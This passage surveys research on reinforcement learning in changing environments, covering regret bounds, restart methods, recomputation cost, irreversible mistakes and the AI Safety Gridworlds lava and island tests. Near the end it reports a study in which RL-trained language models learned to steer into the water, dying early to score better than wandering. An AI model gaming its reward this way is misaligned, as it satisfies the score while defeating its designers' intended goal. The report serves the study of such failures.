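Much of the research in 2026 concerns how much data an agent needs to find the robust policy for a given radius. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. The best earlier upper and lower bounds on the number of samples differed by a factor that grows as the discount factor γ approaches 1 and as the rarest transition gets rarer. For γ = 0.9 and a rarest transition of probability 0.2, that factor is around 100. Wang and colleagues give tighter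 bounds, and their lower bound holds for every radius. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much data algorithms need to learn robust action values, and how that amount depends on the radius and γ. This work makes it possible to find robust policies with less data, but it doesn't help with choosing the radius.

### Measuring repeated change

An agent that keeps learning doesn't have to settle for one cautious policy. The usual measure of its performance is dynamic regret, which adds up its regret over all episodes m, each time against the best policy for the environment as it is in that episode:

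```
dynamic regret = Σ_m [ V*_m(s_m) − V_m^π(s_m) ]
```

Here s_m is the starting state, V*_m is the best achievable value in episode m, and V_m^π is the value of the policy the agent follows.

No algorithm can keep this sum small if the environment changes completely at every step. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, therefore limit the total change with a variation budget. For transitions, it is

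```
B_p = Σ_t max_{s,a} Σ_s′ | P_{t+1}(s′ | s, a) − P_t(s′ | s, a) |
```

and a similar budget, B_r, covers rewards. When the robot's door rusts from p = 0.8 to 0.1, the probability of reaching the goal falls by 0.7 and the probability of staying at A rises by 0.7, so the change uses 1.4 of the budget. A slow decline from 0.8 to 0.1 also uses 1.4. So does each return trip, which means that a door that alternates between the two conditions every day uses up budget in proportion to time.

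The budget is a crude measure of difficulty. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 0.8 against the budget, even though pushing is still the best action. The formula takes the maximum over states and actions, so a software update that alters a thousand transitions at once uses no more of the budget than one that alters only the transition that changes most.

### Restarting and forgetting

The simplest way to cope with old data is to throw it away at regular intervals. Suppose the agent restarts its learning every L steps. Learning an environment from scratch costs about √L in regret, and there are T/L restarts in T steps, so the total cost of relearning is about T/√L. Between restarts, the agent relies on data that are up to L steps old. If the total variation is Δ, this costs about Δ · L. The two costs are equal when

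```
L = (T / Δ)^(2/3),   which gives a total regret of about Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3)
```

Ignoring constants and the size of the environment, an agent that runs for a million steps with a total variation of 1 should restart about every 10,000 steps. With a total variation of 1,000, it should restart every 100 steps, and its average loss per step is ten times as large.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, prove a bound of this form for an algorithm called RestartQ-UCB, along with a lower bound that applies to every algorithm:

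```
upper bound:  Õ( S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · Δ^(1/3) · H · T^(2/3) )

lower bound:  Ω( S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · Δ^(1/3) · H^(2/3) · T^(2/3) )
```

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, Δ the combined variation budget for rewards and transitions, H the number of steps in an episode, and T the total number of steps. Õ means "at most this order of magnitude", ignoring constants and logarithms, and Ω means "at least this order of magnitude" in the worst case. The bounds differ only by a factor of H^(1/3), which is about 2.2 for ten-step episodes.

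*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) sketches why a lower bound has this form, for a simpler problem without states. An opponent divides time into blocks of L steps and sets a new problem in each. The problems differ so little that each change uses little of the budget, and the agent can barely detect the change before the block ends, so each block still adds about √L to the regret. The opponent's best block length is (T/Δ)^(2/3), the same as the agent's best restart interval.

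If the total change Δ is fixed, the average regret per step falls towards zero as T grows, but halving it takes eight times as many steps. If changes keep coming at a constant rate, Δ grows in proportion to T, and so do both bounds. The agent then loses a constant amount per step forever, and no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Making the changes eight times rarer only halves the loss.

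The bounds are also weak at realistic scales. One example is an environment with 100 states, 10 actions and ten-step episodes, in which one door rusts, so that Δ = 1.4. Ignoring hidden constants, the upper bound falls below the trivial limit of 1 per step only after 1.4 million steps, or 140,000 episodes.

A full restart discards knowledge that is still correct. When the door rusts, RestartQ-UCB eventually discards what it learned about the detour too. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a significant gap between the algorithm's theoretical guarantee and its measured performance, and argues that most environments have structure that an algorithm could exploit. The package server's recurring slow mornings are one example of such structure, although the budget counts each one as a new change.

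Restarts do have one advantage over waiting for failures, because a robot that used them would eventually discover a dormant change such as the shortened detour. After each restart, RestartQ-UCB assigns every action the highest possible value, so the agent tries all of them again.

### When averaging recent data misleads

Cheung and colleagues use a sliding window instead of restarts, so the agent learns only from the most recent W steps. This causes a problem that doesn't arise with a fixed P. Suppose a wall has two doors, exactly one of which is open at any time, and a robot happens to try each door while it is shut. In its recent data, both doors are almost always shut, although the robot could have passed through the wall in one step at any time.

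One way to handle repeated changes is to widen the agent's confidence intervals, so that it considers transition functions somewhat further from its data, and then plan with the most favourable one. This optimism makes sense for an agent that can correct its mistakes. A robust MDP also uses a set of plausible transition functions, but plans for the worst one.

With this method, Cheung and colleagues obtain a regret that grows with T^(3/4), which is worse than T^(2/3). They can do this without knowing the budget in advance by using a second algorithm to tune the window. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, recover the T^(2/3) rate, also without knowing the budget. According to Mao and colleagues, Wei and Luo's algorithm has a worse dependence on the episode length, is complicated, and has to keep many copies of a simpler learner in memory.

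### The cost of recalculating

Regret bounds measure lost reward but don't account for computing time. A planner that learns exactly what has changed still has to compute new values, and Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) prove in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* that this can take almost as long as computing them from scratch.

They consider the smallest possible change, which moves some probability from one next state to another for a single state and action. The planner only has to keep an approximate value for the starting state. In the worst case, each such update takes time of the order of

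```
(S · A · H)^(1 − o(1))
```

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as the problem grows. The time is therefore nearly proportional to the size of the whole problem. Even a very rough answer is hard to maintain. No faster method can reliably distinguish a sequence of environments in which the best value is sometimes at least H/4 from one in which it never exceeds H/100. The proof relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

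Adding a new action is much easier to handle than changing an existing one, and the update time depends on the number of steps and the required accuracy. A new action can only raise values, so each state's value can rise noticeably only a limited number of times. Changes to an existing action can raise and lower the same values repeatedly.

Papadimitriou and Peng see their result as support for algorithms that restart. The result describes the worst case, and many real changes affect few values. If the robot's door jams, the planner only has to compare two routes again, which takes almost no time. But in a building where thousands of routes depend on one door, the planner still has a lot to recompute once it knows the new p.

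### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

All these regret bounds assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Cheung and colleagues require that the agent can get from any state to any other at all times. Their bound is proportional to the diameter, which is the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another for the hardest pair of states, using the best policy for that pair. Mao and colleagues use episodes, so the agent restarts after H steps regardless of what it has done. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes weak communication, which allows for some states that the agent eventually leaves for good but requires that it can get from any remaining state to any other.

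If one state has no exit, the diameter is infinite and the bound of Cheung and colleagues is useless. Suppose somebody removes the floor behind the robot's door. The door looks the same, but if it opens, the robot falls down a shaft and never works again. The robot has n runs left and no information about whether the floor is there.

- If the floor is gone and the robot soon opens the door, it loses the 0.81 per run that the detour would have earned, for a regret of about 0.81n.
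- If the floor is there and the robot never opens the door, its regret is 0.166n.

Waiting doesn't help, because the detour provides no evidence about the floor. The best compromise is to use the detour for the first 83% of the runs and then risk the door, which limits the regret to about 0.14n in either case, the lowest limit any policy can guarantee. The regret per run therefore doesn't shrink as n grows, even though the environment changed at most once.

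A classic test of such dangers is the lava world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments from DeepMind. The agent must cross a bridge over a lake of lava. It loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. After training, the experimenters shift the bridge up or down by one square.

Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms that were recent at the time, Rainbow and A2C, after training each for a million steps. In the changed world, their average returns were −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The agents could see the whole grid, including the new position of the bridge, but hadn't learned to use this information. Leike and colleagues suggest either a policy that senses the lava and steers around it, or one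 that keeps as far from the lava as possible in case it has moved. The second is a robust policy in the robust MDP sense.

Another of their environments is an island where the robot breaks if it enters the water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. This is successful learning by the standards of a regret bound, but a physical robot would have broken the first time and been unable to continue learning.

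More recent agents have also had trouble with the island. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), small language models scored far below zero in the lava world without training but did well after reinforcement learning. On the island, however, training taught the smaller models to head for the water, because dying there after five steps scores about −5, while wandering until time runs out scores −100. A 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one training run, but not consistently.

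A sensible agent would learn by trial where mistakes do little harm and plan for the worst case where they are permanent. The robot can safely push a door three times to find out whether it is broken, but it shouldn't step on a floor to find out whether it will hold. The agent therefore has to know which mistakes are permanent, but a change it hasn't been told about can make a previously harmless action fatal.
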